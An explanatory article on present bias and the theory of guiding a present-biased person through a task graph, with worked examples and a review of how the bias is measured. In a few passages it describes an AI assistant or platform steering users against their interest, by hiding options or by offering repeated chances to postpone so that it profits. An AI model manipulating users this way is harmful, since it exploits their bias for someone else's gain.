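# How far an AI assistant that curates choices can steer a present-biased user

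## Present bias and the assistant that sets the options

Present bias is the tendency to weigh immediate costs and rewards more heavily than all later ones. It leads people to put off unpleasant work and to abandon projects they had good reason to finish. It also gives some power to whoever lists their options for what to do next. Suppose a person asks an AI assistant how to get an overdue tax return done, and the assistant lists three ways but leaves out a fourth that would have looked easiest to start. The person picks from the three, and the omission may change how they spend the next month and whether they file the return at all.

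Curation means adding or removing options that a user can choose. How far it can steer a present-biased user is partly a mathematical question, which computer scientists have studied since 2014. In their model, a "principal", such as a teacher or a platform, edits someone else's options. Treating an AI assistant as the principal is an interpretation that adds assumptions of its own.

### From discounted utility to a network of tasks

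The worry about immediate gratification goes back at least to the ancient Greeks, as O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, remark. The formal story starts in 1937, when the economist Paul Samuelson published a five-page article with what became the discounted-utility model. A person in this model adds up their well-being over all future periods, and gives the well-being k periods away the weight

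D(k) = (1 / (1 + ρ))^k

where ρ is the discount rate, a single number for the person's impatience. Samuelson was after something else at the time. Fiévet (2022), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, points out that the article is mainly about measuring utility and deals with choice over time only indirectly. Samuelson even called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise such a sum. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, recount how economists adopted the model almost at once anyway, for its simplicity and its likeness to compound interest. They also report that virtually every assumption behind it fails in at least some situations.

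The most important of those assumptions for planning is that the weight shrinks by the same proportion in every period, so a person who follows the model never changes their mind merely because time has passed. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, give a counterexample. Someone who is asked in February to choose between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15 will take the seven hours. Given the same choice on the morning of April 1, most people are apt to put the work off.

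Raising the discount rate does not make the constant-rate model realistic. O'Donoghue and Rabin calculate that someone who cares 1 percent less about tomorrow than about today would, at a constant rate, give well-being a year from now a weight of 0.99^365, or about 0.026. Nobody cares forty times more about today than about the same day next year, so any noticeable impatience over a day or a week suggests that people give the present special weight.

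Akerlof (1991), in *Procrastination and Obedience*, had a simple way to put that into a model: a "salience factor" that makes immediate costs loom larger than later ones. (The obedience half of the paper bears on curation too. Akerlof held there that the selective elimination of contrary information reinforces a course of action that people have already begun.) Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, then took a formula that Phelps and Pollak had devised in 1968 for altruism between generations, and used it for the conflict between a person's present and future selves. The weights on successive periods run

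1, βδ, βδ², βδ³, …

Here δ stands for ordinary long-run patience. The person also multiplies everything that comes after the present by the bias factor β, which is above 0 and at most 1, where β = 1 means no bias. Laibson called this "quasi-hyperbolic" discounting because it approximates the hyperbolic curves that psychologists had fitted to the behaviour of animals and people. Akerlof's version is the special case δ = 1.

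This formula accounts for the April example. With δ = 1, the February comparison is 7β against 8β, so the person prefers seven hours whatever β is. On April 1 the comparison is 7 against 8β, so anyone with β below 7/8 postpones. β may not capture all of the psychology, however. O'Donoghue and Rabin believe that the vast majority of the bias is about "now", but they concede that few studies have compared this formula directly with the alternatives.

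Akerlof and Laibson also disagreed about whether people foresee their own present bias. Akerlof assumed people are naive, meaning they plan as if their future selves will follow today's plan. Laibson assumed they are sophisticated, meaning they foresee their future bias and plan around it. Naive and sophisticated users have the same β and differ only in what they expect. O'Donoghue and Rabin complained that neither Akerlof nor Laibson had argued for his assumption. They think people are partly naive and partly sophisticated, because people join savings clubs to commit themselves to saving but also repeatedly predict that they will have the willpower tomorrow.

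By 2014, economists could explain procrastination, abandoned projects and the usefulness of deadlines, but usually with a separate model for each. *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2014) put them all into one framework by representing the person's situation as a network. The user in this model is naive and has δ = 1, so all discounting comes from β. The framework lets researchers ask questions about every possible network at once, such as which arrangement of tasks wastes the most effort and which options a designer should remove.

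### The task graph

A task graph is a network without loops whose points are states of progress and whose arrows are possible actions, each with a cost. Belova, Dementiev and colleagues (2024), in *How to Guide a Present-Biased Agent Through Prescribed Tasks?*, write the whole model as a list of six things:

- G, the network itself;
- w, which gives each action its cost, a whole number of zero or more;
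- s, the point where the user starts;
- t, the goal;
- β, the user's bias factor;
- r, the reward for reaching the goal.

Standing at any point, the user looks at every route from there to the goal. If a route consists of the actions e₁, e₂, …, eₚ in that order, its perceived cost is

w(e₁) + β · (w(e₂) + w(e₃) + … + w(eₚ)).

The user compares the routes, takes the first step of the one with the lowest perceived cost, and then plans again from the new point, ignoring the old plan. A fixed rule breaks ties. If the lowest perceived cost exceeds βr, the user quits and gets nothing for the effort already spent. The reward counts as "later" even when one step remains, so at the last step the user weighs the full cost of that step against βr. The size of the reward affects whether the user continues, but not which route looks best.

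Costs in this model are best read as effort or unpleasantness. O'Donoghue and Rabin stress that present bias concerns when a person feels something, which may not be when money changes hands. The model also treats the whole next step as "now", whether it takes an hour or a fortnight.

The costs in the following example are those of Kleinberg and Oren; the tax return is a story to go with them. A user with β = 1/2 can finish the return in three ways:

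- The long start: 16 hours to collect and enter everything, then 2 hours of checking and 2 of filing. True cost 20.
- The even pace: 8 hours of sorting papers, 8 of careful entry, 8 of checking and filing. True cost 24.
- The late crunch: the same 8 hours of sorting, 2 hours of typing in rough totals, then 16 hours of putting the mistakes right and filing. True cost 26.

At the outset, the long start has a perceived cost of 16 + ½(2 + 2) = 18, the even pace 8 + ½(8 + 8) = 16, and the late crunch 8 + ½(2 + 16) = 17. The user chooses the even pace and sorts the papers, then compares the remaining options. The tasks haven't changed, but careful entry now has a perceived cost of 8 + ½ · 8 = 12, and rough totals 2 + ½ · 16 = 10. So the user types in rough totals and ends up with the late crunch, which they never planned and which has the highest total cost of the three.

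The same arithmetic explains why a user quits partway through a project. Kleinberg and Oren describe a project with two steps, costing 1 and 4, and a reward of 7. At β = 1/2, the user perceives a total cost of 1 + ½ · 4 = 3 and a reward of ½ · 7 = 3.5, so the user begins. At the second step, the cost is a full 4 but the reward still looks like 3.5, so the user gives up.

### What the assistant can change, and to what end

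The assistant can remove options, by deleting arrows from the network, or add options from a given set, provided that no loop results. It may remove or add at most k options, where k is the intervention budget. Belova and colleagues treated removal and addition as separate problems. In a later paper, *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent*, Belova, Dementiev and colleagues (2026) combined them and looked for the smallest total number of edits. Both papers assume that the principal, here the assistant, knows the user's bias exactly, which a real assistant cannot count on.

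Removing just one option can have a considerable effect. In the tax example, suppose the user values a finished return as much as 36 hours of effort, or alternatively 32. The perceived reward is then 18 or 16 hours. The rule gives the following outcomes for the two cases.

| What the assistant removes | Reward of 36 | Reward of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Late crunch, 26 hours | Late crunch, 26 hours |
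| Rough totals | Even pace, 24 hours | Even pace, 24 hours |
| Sorting the papers first | Long start, 20 hours | User never begins |
| Careful entry | Late crunch, 26 hours | User never begins |

In the third row, hiding the sorting step leaves only the route that takes the fewest hours overall. This saves the user with the higher reward six hours. The user with the lower reward perceives the effort as 18 and the reward as 16, so they do not start, although the benefit is worth 32 and the work takes only 20 hours. In the last row, removing the careful entry option stops the lower-reward user from starting, even though neither user ever carries it out. When the option is available, that user starts only because they intend to use it.

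An assistant may make such edits with any of three aims. The first is for the user to reach the goal by any route. A reduced set of options in which the user does this without quitting is called a motivating subgraph. The second aim is for the user to carry out particular actions on the way, called the prescribed tasks, which Belova and colleagues collect in a set T. The first aim is the case in which T is empty. The third aim is for the user to avoid certain actions. Belova and colleagues do not pose this as a separate problem, but it overlaps with the second, because when two actions lie on routes that exclude each other, steering the user towards one steers them away from the other. If the assistant can delete an unwanted action, the user cannot take it, but the deletion may make them quit, as the last row of the table showed.

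The formulas contain nothing about whose interest the goal serves. The calculation is the same whether the prescribed task is a medical check-up or a subscription. In some of the networks in the later version of *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, the user reaches the goal only if the designer offers an option that the user will not end up taking. Kleinberg and Oren (2018) acknowledge that this can amount to deception by the designer, but add that it can also be benign. Their example is a person who takes up the violin in the mistaken belief that they will work hard enough to become a concert performer, and who gets real value from playing anyway. They are more concerned about what they call "exploitive" designs, in which a designer motivates the user with intermediate rewards that the user will never reach.

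Judging whether the assistant helps or harms a user requires a standard other than the user's view at any one moment, because that view changes at every step. O'Donoghue and Rabin favour judging outcomes as the person would with β = 1, which in the task graph means comparing the total actual effort with the full reward. Economists have not agreed on this criterion, but O'Donoghue and Rabin report that it often leads to the same conclusion as the main alternative, which counts the person's preferences at every moment. By the β = 1 standard, hiding the sorting step leaves the first user six hours better off and the second user six hours worse off, because the second gives up a net benefit of 32 − 26 hours.

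"How far" the assistant can steer therefore has more than one meaning. It can mean which routes the assistant can produce. With a reward of 36, the assistant can produce any of the three with at most one removal. With a reward of 32, no number of removals will produce the long start, because taking away the other routes doesn't bring its perceived cost below 18. "How far" can also mean how much the steering increases or reduces the user's true effort and lost reward. Finally, it can mean how many changes the assistant needs, which matters because a person may well notice when half the options are gone.

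### What makes a steering problem hard

A computer can easily predict what the user will do with a given list of options, even in a large network, by running a shortest-path calculation at each point along the way. Choosing the list is harder. The obvious method is to try every set of at most k removals and simulate the user on each. With 100 options, there are about 5,000 such sets for k = 2, 79 million for k = 5, and 19 trillion for k = 10.

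A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also yield fast methods for a very large family of other problems, many of which researchers have failed to solve quickly despite decades of effort. "Fast" means that the running time grows like some fixed power of the size of the input. No known method is fast on every instance of an NP-hard problem, and most researchers believe none is possible. NP-hardness concerns the worst instances, so a typical one may still be easy. It also concerns how the running time grows with the input, so it gives no protection to a user who faces a short list. Ten options have only 1,024 subsets, and a phone can check them all in an instant.

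When a problem is NP-hard, a fast approximation method can sometimes still find an answer within a guaranteed factor of the best one. For example, if the problem is to find the smallest reward that will still get the user to the goal, a 2-approximation finds a reward at most twice as large as necessary. For some problems, researchers can prove that no fast method guarantees a given factor unless NP-hard problems can themselves be solved quickly.

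The other way is to look for the feature of an instance that makes the problem hard. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if an algorithm can solve large instances quickly as long as one stated feature, such as the budget k or the number of steps on the longest route, stays small. If the feature is the budget, the running time is f(k) · nᶜ, where n is the size of the input, c is a constant, and f depends only on k but may grow arbitrarily fast. Trying everything takes roughly nᵏ steps. For n = 1,000 and k = 10, a method that takes 2ᵏ · n steps needs about a million, while one that takes nᵏ steps needs 10³⁰. When researchers call a problem W[1]-hard for some feature, they mean there is strong evidence that no fixed-parameter method exists for that feature. There may still be one for a different feature or for two features taken together.

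## Predicting what the user does without the assistant

An assistant steers a user only if the user does something they would not have done without it. The baseline for estimating its influence is therefore the path the user takes when every option is visible. A computer can calculate this path for a naive user whose β is known.

### The procedure

The calculation has four steps:

1. Start at the goal and work backwards, recording for every point the true cost of the cheapest route from there to the goal. This is the point's remaining distance.
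2. At the user's current point, take each available action and add its cost to β times the remaining distance of the point it leads to.
3. If the lowest of these sums exceeds βr, the user quits. Otherwise, the user takes the action with the lowest sum.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 from the new point until the user reaches the goal or quits.

Tang, Teng and colleagues (2014) express the user's choice as one rule in *Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning*: from u, go to the point v with the smallest c(u, v) + β · d(v), where c is the cost of the action and d is the remaining distance. This gives the same answer as comparing whole routes, because among routes that begin with the same action, the one with the lowest perceived cost also has the lowest remaining cost. It is also much faster, since a project with thirty two-way choices in a row can have more than a billion routes, but the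 computer needs to look at each arrow only a few times.

The user's naivety comes in at step 2, which uses the cheapest remaining route rather than the one that the user will really take.

Belova and colleagues give the example of Alice, a PhD student who can reach her degree through different sequences of research projects. Her β is 1/3 and the degree is worth 24 to her, so the reward looks like 8. She has three routes:

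- s–a–b–c–t, with costs 6, 2, 2 and 2. Total 12.
- s–a–d–t, with costs 6, 1 and 6. Total 13.
- s–a–d–e–t, with costs 6, 1, 3 and 7. Total 17.

The remaining distances are 12 from s, 6 from a, 4 from b, 2 from c, 6 from d and 7 from e. The procedure then runs as follows.

| Alice is at | Perceived cost of each option | Her choice | Her plan for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | To a: 6 + ⅓ · 6 = 8 | a | b, c, t |
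| a | To b: 2 + ⅓ · 4 = 3⅓; to d: 1 + ⅓ · 6 = 3 | d | t |
| d | To t: 6; to e: 3 + ⅓ · 7 = 5⅓ | e | t |
| e | To t: 7 | t | Finished |

Alice starts on the lowest-cost route, which has a total cost of 12, but she changes her plan at a and again at d, and her total cost rises to 17. At a, switching seems to save her only a third of a unit, but it adds 1 to the total. At d, switching seems to save only two-thirds of a unit, but it adds 4.

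The prediction is also sensitive to small changes in the reward and the task costs. At the start, the perceived cost exactly equals the perceived reward, so Alice would never begin if the reward were 23. If the step from a to d cost 1.4 instead of 1, that route would have a perceived cost of 3.4, compared with 3⅓ for her original plan, so she would keep to the plan and incur a total cost of 12. An error of 0.4 in the cost of one task can therefore change the predicted total by 5.

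Exact ties also make the user's choices hard to predict. Belova and colleagues assume that the user breaks ties by a fixed order of the arrows. Dementiev, Fomin and Ignatiev (2021), in *Inconsistent Planning*, find it hard to imagine anyone planning that way. They construct networks in which tie-breaking alone can create a gap between the lowest and highest totals that grows exponentially with the number of points.

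Their alternative is for the user to toss a coin. In their example, a researcher with β = 1/2 has to write reviews by Friday, which takes 6 hours, and can put this off each day by spending 3 hours on something else. To the researcher, putting it off for a day seems to take 3 + ½ · 6 = 6 hours, the same as starting now. If the researcher tosses a fair coin each day from Monday to Thursday to decide whether to start, there is a 1 in 2 chance of spending only 6 hours, and a 1 in 16 chance of still having the reviews to write on Friday, for a total of 18 hours. The average is about 8.8 hours.

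In large networks with ties and very large costs, it is computationally hard to find the probability that the total cost stays under a given limit. But Dementiev and colleagues prove that a computer can quickly find the lowest, highest and average totals, so an assistant could still forecast a range.

### Repeated postponement

Alice's extra cost was limited because she soon ran out of ways to change her mind. A user who can put off the same job repeatedly may do worse. Suppose that finishing a job now costs 8, each postponement costs 3, β is 1/2 and the reward is 20. Postponing once and then finishing appears to cost 3 + ½ · 8 = 7, while finishing now costs 8. The user therefore postpones, intending to finish next time, but then faces the same comparison and postpones again.

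If the deadline allows five postponements, the user gives up 5 · 3 + 8 = 23 in total, which is 3 more than the reward. Finishing at once would have left them 12 ahead, and even never starting would have been better than postponing.

The option of quitting does not help this user. They would quit if the remaining work looked like more than 10, but it never looks like more than 8. The work they have already done does not affect the decision.

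The story is a version of one Akerlof told about himself. *Time-Inconsistent Planning* recounts that he put off posting a parcel day after day for months, until a friend offered to include it in a larger shipment.

In general, if finishing costs c and each postponement costs x, the user postpones whenever x + βc < c, which with the numbers above means any x below 4. This condition is the same on every occasion, so the user either finishes immediately or waits until the deadline. In *Procrastination with Variable Present Bias*, Gravin, Immorlica and colleagues (2016) consider this prediction too stark and expect real people to delay for a while and then finish.

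A stronger bias makes the outcome worse. With β = 0.3, the perceived cost of postponing is 3 + 0.3 · 8 = 5.4 and the perceived reward is 6, so the user carries on. At the deadline, the cost of finishing is no longer discounted, so the user weighs 8 against a perceived reward of 6 and quits, having incurred a cost of 15 and received no reward.

### How large the waste can become

The cost ratio is the user's total cost divided by the cost of the lowest-cost route. It is 17/12, or about 1.4, for Alice, and 23/8, or about 2.9, for the user who postpones five times. In the postponement example, each further delay adds 3 to the total cost, so the ratio rises steadily.

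It rises much faster if delay also makes the job harder. Gravin and colleagues describe a student whose homework depends on today's lecture. The effort doubles every day as the student's memory of the lecture fades, while waiting takes no effort. Suppose the homework takes 1 unit of effort today and the student's β is 0.4. Doing it tomorrow seems to take only 0.4 · 2 = 0.8 units, so the student waits. The next day, the choice is between 2 and 0.4 · 4 = 1.6, so the student waits again. After ten days, the homework takes 1,024 units. Kleinberg and Oren use the same construction in *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, and it works for any daily growth factor between 1 and 1/β.

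The waste cannot grow without limit in a network of a given size. Suppose the user moves from v to u. The cheapest route from v was available, and its perceived cost was at most its true cost, d(v). The user chose u instead, so

c(v, u) + β · d(u) ≤ d(v).

Applying this at each step of a path with costs c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on gives

d(s) ≥ c₁ + βc₂ + β²c₃ + …

In a network with n points, a path has at most n − 1 steps, so every weight on the right is at least β^(n−2). The user's total cost is therefore at most (1/β)^(n−2) times the minimum. For Alice's network of seven points, this limit is 3⁵ = 243, far above 1.4.

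The shape of the network gives a sharper limit. A fan is a chain of points, each with its own direct link, or spoke, to one common point. The postponement example has this shape, with one spoke to the goal for each occasion on which the user could finish. Kleinberg and Oren proved that if the cost ratio is exponential in the number of points in the network, the network must contain a fan whose number of spokes is at least a fixed fraction of that number. Finding the fan may require ignoring the direction of the arrows, deleting parts of the network and merging neighbouring points.

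Their proof tracks the remaining distance to the goal at each point on the user's path. This distance can grow by a factor of at most 1/β in one step, so a user who ends up very far from the goal must have passed through every level of distance in between. The spokes are the unused shortest routes to the goal from the last point on each level, which leave the user's path and do not rejoin it on the way to the farthest point.

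Tang and colleagues then found that, for any k above 1, a network containing no fan with k spokes has a cost ratio of at most (1/β)^(k−2), and that some networks reach this limit. Alice's network contains a fan with three spokes but none with four, so her ratio could not have exceeded 3² = 9, whatever the projects cost.

A large fan is necessary but not sufficient for extreme waste. The postponement example has six spokes, and for β = 1/2 the theorem would permit a ratio of 32, but the actual ratio is only 2.9 because the job never gets harder. Gravin and colleagues show that if the remaining distance never exceeds the starting distance, the ratio grows at most in proportion to the number of steps. Their example is a runner training for a marathon, who loses fitness by skipping sessions but does not fall below their starting level.

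The exponential results also assume that the user has to reach the goal. If the student can give up and the homework is worth 20, the student perceives the reward as 8. After four delays, doing the homework takes 16 units of work and delaying again seems to take 12.8. Both exceed 8, so the student gives up and misses a reward of 20 that was available for 1 unit of work. More generally, a user who is free to quit never takes a step that requires more than βr units of work, so the total work can be very large only if the reward is very large or there are many steps.

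### Covering and hitting tasks

Mathematicians could choose any costs they liked when building the worst-case networks. *Present-Biased Optimization* (Fomin, Fraigniaud and Golovach, 2021) studies more specific kinds of task, in which the user has to assemble a collection of items. At each stage, the user plans the collection with the lowest perceived cost, does the easiest item in it, and then plans again.

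The main example is a reader who wants to learn a set of concepts from books. Suppose there are 40 concepts and β = 1/2. At any stage, the reader can spend 10 days on a thick book that covers all the remaining concepts, or 1 day on a digest that covers one. To the reader, a digest now and a thick book later seems to take 1 + ½ · 10 = 6 days, which is less than the 10 days for starting the thick book now. The reader picks a digest, makes the same choice each day after that, and ends up reading 40 digests in 40 days.

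That is a ratio of 4, and it cannot grow as fast as it did for the student with the homework. Reading a digest never makes the remaining concepts harder to learn, so completing a half-finished collection takes no more effort than starting from scratch. No single item therefore takes more effort than the best complete collection, so the ratio after k items is at most k.

Fomin and colleagues obtain different limits on the ratio for two families of task. Both limits depend on OPT, the cost of the best collection, with all costs in whole numbers. In a covering task, such as the one with the books, the limit is d · OPT if no book covers more than d concepts. In a hitting task, the user has to choose items so that every group on a list contains at least one of them, as when choosing meeting times so that each colleague can attend at least one. If each colleague offers d times, the limit is d!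 · (OPT/β)^d. For d = 3, OPT = 5 and β = 1/2, the covering limit is 15 and the hitting limit is 6,000. Both limits assume that the user never plans to include a superfluous item. They cap the ratio but don't predict it, so the larger number doesn't mean that people who arrange meetings waste effort on that scale.

The result also depends on whether the user is collecting gains or incurring costs. When the user collects gains and undervalues the later ones, Fomin and colleagues show that the best possible total is at most 1/β times what the user gets. With β = 1/2, the user always gets at least half of the best possible total.

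They also show that changes of plan cause the extreme losses. If the user may only choose items that were in all their earlier plans, the ratio is at most 1/β. The first plan's perceived cost is at most OPT, and a plan's perceived cost is at least β times its true cost, so the first plan's true cost is at most OPT/β. The same reasoning applies to a task graph. Alice's first plan could have cost her at most three times the minimum, and it was in fact the cheapest route.

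### Room to help and room to harm

The difference between the effort the user spends and the effort the easiest route takes is the most that an assistant could save by removing options. It is 5 for Alice and 15 for the user who postpones. If the ratio of the two is already 1, removing options cannot reduce the effort and may increase it or lead the user to quit. A large ratio does not guarantee that the assistant can achieve the saving. In the tax example with a reward of 32, no removal led the user to the easiest route.

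An assistant that serves someone else's interests may benefit from the same gap. A platform that collects the 3 units each time the user postpones would earn 15 from a user who values the whole job at 20. It could do this without hiding anything, just by leaving the option to postpone on the list. An assistant that offers "remind me tomorrow" at every stage of a job that gets harder with delay could create a fan where there was none. The size of the possible harm, like that of the possible benefit, depends on how biased the user is, how many chances there are to delay, and how quickly delay makes the job harder.

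A forecast based on the task graph alone may exaggerate how much effort the user would waste without the assistant, because people usually work among others. *Competition Alleviates Present Bias in Task Completion* (Saraf, Karlin and Morgenstern, 2020) studies two equally biased, naive users who race for a prize and share it if they tie. With the homework costs and β = 0.4, a prize of 1 is enough that neither user gains by waiting if the other does the work immediately. If the forecast ignores this rivalry, the assistant will be credited with an improvement that might have happened without it. However, competition doesn't reliably prevent delay. With ten chances to delay, both users waiting until the last day is also a stable outcome for any prize up to 512.

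### How many different paths there are

The baseline depends on β, but an assistant has to consider only a manageable number of possible baselines. Kleinberg and Oren proved that in any task graph, all values of β together produce at most as many different paths as there are arrows, which is fewer than n² for n points. The total number of routes through the graph can be exponentially larger.

This is because, at each point in the network, the perceived cost of going to a neighbour v is c + β · d(v), which is a straight line when plotted against β. The user picks the neighbour whose line is lowest. Each line can be lowest over only one unbroken range of β, so as β rises from 0 to 1, the user never returns to an arrow after abandoning it. Each time the user's path changes, at least one of its arrows drops out for good, so the path can't change more times than there are arrows. Kleinberg and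 Oren also showed that some networks produce a number of paths proportional to n².

Alice's network has eight arrows, and each of its three routes occurs for some value of β. With a reward of 24, the possible outcomes are as follows.

| Alice's β | What she does | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Never begins | 0 |
| From 1/3 to 3/7 | s–a–d–e–t | 17 |
| From 3/7 to 1/2 | s–a–d–t | 13 |
| Above 1/2 | s–a–b–c–t | 12 |

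The theorem does not count quitting, but quitting can multiply the number of outcomes by at most the number of points. An assistant can predict what Alice will do if it knows which band her β falls in, even without the exact value. But two of the bands are less than 0.1 wide.

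## Measuring how present-biased a user is

An assistant needs at least a rough value for Alice's β to predict what she will do. Economists estimate β by comparing what a person picks when one option is immediate with what the same person picks when both are in the future.

### Choices about money

The most common method is the choice list, in which a participant chooses repeatedly between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later until the researcher finds a pair the participant values equally. Suppose someone is indifferent between $95 in one month and $100 in two months, and also between $76 today and $100 in one month. Both sums in the first pair are in the future, so β cancels out and δ = 0.95 per month. The second pair gives βδ = 0.76, so β = 0.76/0.95 = 0.8.

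This calculation assumes that $100 is worth twice as much to the person as $50. If value instead grows with the square root of the amount, the same answers give β = √0.8, or about 0.89. Some researchers therefore have participants choose between lotteries to measure separately how value grows with the amount. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2021), in *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias*, warn that this can introduce another error, because people may value risky and certain sums differently.

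The convex time budget, which Andreoni and Sprenger introduced in 2012, avoids lotteries. The participant divides a budget between two dates, and money left for the later date earns interest. If the value of a sum x is x^α, the best division between a sooner payment x₁ and a payment x₂ that comes k periods later satisfies

(x₁ / x₂)^(α−1) = (1 + r) · δᵏ · β,

where r is the interest rate over the delay (here, not the reward). The factor β appears only if the sooner date is today. Changing the interest rate reveals α, changing the delay reveals δ, and moving the sooner date from the future to today reveals β. Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets*, found that studies that estimated β this way asked 22 such questions on average.

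Money is an imperfect way to measure present bias, because someone who receives $50 today may not spend it until next month. A short delay in payment may also hide the bias. Researchers often pay the "immediate" sum a few hours late so that both payments are equally inconvenient to collect, and *How Soon Is Now?* suggests that this may be why many studies find little bias for money. Its experiment, with 494 participants in Kenya, compared payment right after the session with payment at the close of the same business day. Only the immediate payments produced present bias, with β between 0.90 and 0.92. Imai and colleagues likewise found lower β in studies that paid by the end of the session than in those that paid by the end of the day.

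### Choices about work

Real-effort experiments replace the money with tedious tasks, and people feel the tedium when they do them. Participants choose how to divide the tasks between two dates, once in advance and again when the first date arrives.

For example, suppose someone has 50 tasks to divide between two days, δ is 1, and the unpleasantness of a day's work grows with the square of the number of tasks. In advance, the person chooses 25 and 25 whatever their β is. On the first day, they choose a split in which the first day's tasks divided by the second day's equals β. A split of 24 and 26 gives β = 24/26, or about 0.92, while a β of 1/2 would produce about 17 and 33.

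In *Working over Time* (2015), Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger ran experiments on both money and effort. Participants' choices showed very little inconsistency over time for money and considerably more for effort. Their bias in dividing the work also helped predict whether they wanted a binding commitment, which suggests that the measure captures something that matters to people and isn't just a product of the calculation.

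In *Temptation*, Reddinger (2025) had workers divide about thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, and compared choices made two days ahead with choices made when the work was imminent. He found far more present bias when the choice was certain to take effect. Experimenters who carry out only one of a person's many choices, picked at random, may therefore underestimate the bias of someone who is actually about to start work.

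### The pooled estimates

Imai and colleagues collected 220 estimates from 28 articles that used convex time budgets, 24 of them for effort. *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) covers 86 studies and is not limited to one method.

| Meta-analysis | What people chose about | Average β |
|---|---|---|
| Imai and colleagues | Money | 0.98 |
| Imai and colleagues | Effort | 0.88 |
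| Cheung and colleagues | Money | 0.94 (95% interval 0.91 to 0.97) |
| Cheung and colleagues | Anything other than money | 0.75 (95% interval 0.64 to 0.86) |

The 0.75 estimate covers both consumption and effort, and Cheung and colleagues report weaker bias for effort than for consumption. So a value around 0.9 is probably a better starting point for an assistant that helps with chores and paperwork.

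Even that figure is uncertain, because studies that find a strong bias may be more likely to be published. Imai and colleagues found signs of this, especially in studies of effort. Two methods of correcting for it raise the effort estimate to 0.90 and 0.93. A third extrapolates to a study with no sampling error and gives 0.99, which is statistically indistinguishable from no bias. The effort estimates come from only nine studies, too few to show which correction is right.

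The estimates also differ widely between studies. In Cheung and colleagues' 2021 analysis, the money estimates had a mean of 0.86 but a median of 0.96, because a minority of studies reported very low values. About 57 percent of the money estimates showed significant present bias, 36 percent showed no significant bias, and 7 percent showed the opposite, with people giving extra weight to the future. The bias was stronger among adults in general than among university students, so laboratory results from students may understate it for an assistant's users.

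### Differences between people

An interval of 0.64 to 0.86 describes the uncertainty about an average, not the range that most people fall within. More studies would narrow the interval but would not change how much people differ.

It would therefore help an assistant to measure each user's present bias, but it is unclear how far a measurement in one area carries over to another. Cheung, Tymula and Wang also tested 697 low-income Chinese high-school students with both money and food. Students' present bias for money was moderately correlated with their present bias for food, and the measures of time preference predicted alcohol consumption and academic performance. But Kölle and Wenner found no correlation between an individual's present bias in choices that affected only that person and in choices that involved other people, so a user who puts off their own tax return may still respond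 promptly to a colleague's request.

Whether people foresee their bias has to be measured separately, usually by comparing what they predict they will do with what they then do. In a real-effort experiment accepted for publication in 2026, Cerrone and her co-authors show that assuming people foresee their bias equally well for money and for effort can distort the estimates of other parameters.

### Why the timing of one task reveals so little

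An assistant cannot replace such experiments by observing when the user completes tasks. *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices* (Heidhues and Strack, 2021) proves that present bias cannot be inferred from this timing, even under conditions that favour the observer. For example, someone who always files on the last day looks present-biased but may not be.

In the model, a person has to complete a task once before a deadline. The net benefit of doing it varies randomly from day to day, always with the same probabilities, and only the person sees it. For each day, the observer knows the exact probability that a person who has not yet done the task will do it then.

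Present bias is hard to measure because an unbiased person also has a reason to wait, since tomorrow may be an easier day. Suppose a form is due tomorrow night, and filling it in takes 3 hours on a quiet day and 5 on a busy one, with equal chances. An unbiased user expects the form to take 4 hours tomorrow, so they do it today if today is quiet. A naive user with β = 1/2 treats those 4 hours as 2, so they wait even if today is quiet. If the form instead takes 1 hour on a quiet day and 7 on a busy one, the average is still 4 hours, but the biased user also does it today if today is quiet. An observer who knows only that the user has a 50 percent chance of finishing today therefore cannot tell whether β is 1 or 1/2.

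Heidhues and Strack prove that this holds generally. The probability of doing the task never falls as the deadline approaches, whatever the person's β. If the person is fully naive or fully sophisticated, any such pattern of probabilities is also compatible with every value of β, given a suitable distribution of costs. In one of their examples, two people with different distributions of costs have thirty days to pay a parking fine. One has β = 1, and the other is sophisticated and has β = 0.8. Their probabilities of paying differ by less than half a percentage point on every day, and both have about a 73 percent chance of paying on the last day if they have not paid before.

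Researchers usually deal with this problem by assuming a particular shape for the distribution of costs, but that assumption can determine the answer. Heidhues and Strack considered an unbiased person (β = 1) with five days to finish a task and a uniform distribution of payoffs, and gave the analyst the correct mean, standard deviation and δ. The analyst estimates β at 0.82 when assuming a normal distribution, about 0.76 with a logistic, 0.63 with a Laplace and 0.56 with an extreme-value distribution. Most of these wrong models fit the data almost perfectly, so the analyst would have little reason to suspect an error. More data may not help, since in a variant with a naive person whose true β is 0.9, the estimates eventually get worse as the number of days increases.

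Timing is still informative in two cases. If the user becomes less likely to do the task as the deadline approaches, the model must be wrong for that user, perhaps because they forget or the task is getting harder. If the observer knows the costs, each choice narrows the range of β. Someone who watches Alice follow s–a–d–e–t, and knows what every project costs her, can infer that her β is between 1/3 and 3/7.

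### What an assistant could observe

An assistant can apply the real-effort design to the user's own work by asking on Monday how much of a job the user wants to do on Thursday, then asking again on Thursday. It may observe the same user planning and carrying out hundreds of tasks, whereas a laboratory participant attends only a few sessions.

The assistant could also observe what the user would pay to be rid of a task. Heidhues and Strack suggest offering to have someone else file a person's taxes immediately, without any hassle. An unbiased person waits in the hope of an easier day, so the value of waiting drops quickly as the days run out. It drops more slowly for a present-biased person, because part of the appeal of waiting is putting off the work. But with five days of such data on the unbiased person in their example, an observer who knows δ can only place β between 0.82 and 1.28.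 With twenty days, an observer who knows δ can estimate β closely, but one who doesn't still can't rule out a β as low as 0.84.

A long record of ordinary behaviour has problems of its own:

- **Changing costs.** In the example with 50 tasks, an unbiased person would also move from 25 and 25 to 24 and 26 if the work turned out to be about 8 percent more unpleasant today than on the later date. Random variation of this kind averages out over many tasks. If the user regularly underestimates how busy they will be, it does not average out, and it looks the same as present bias.
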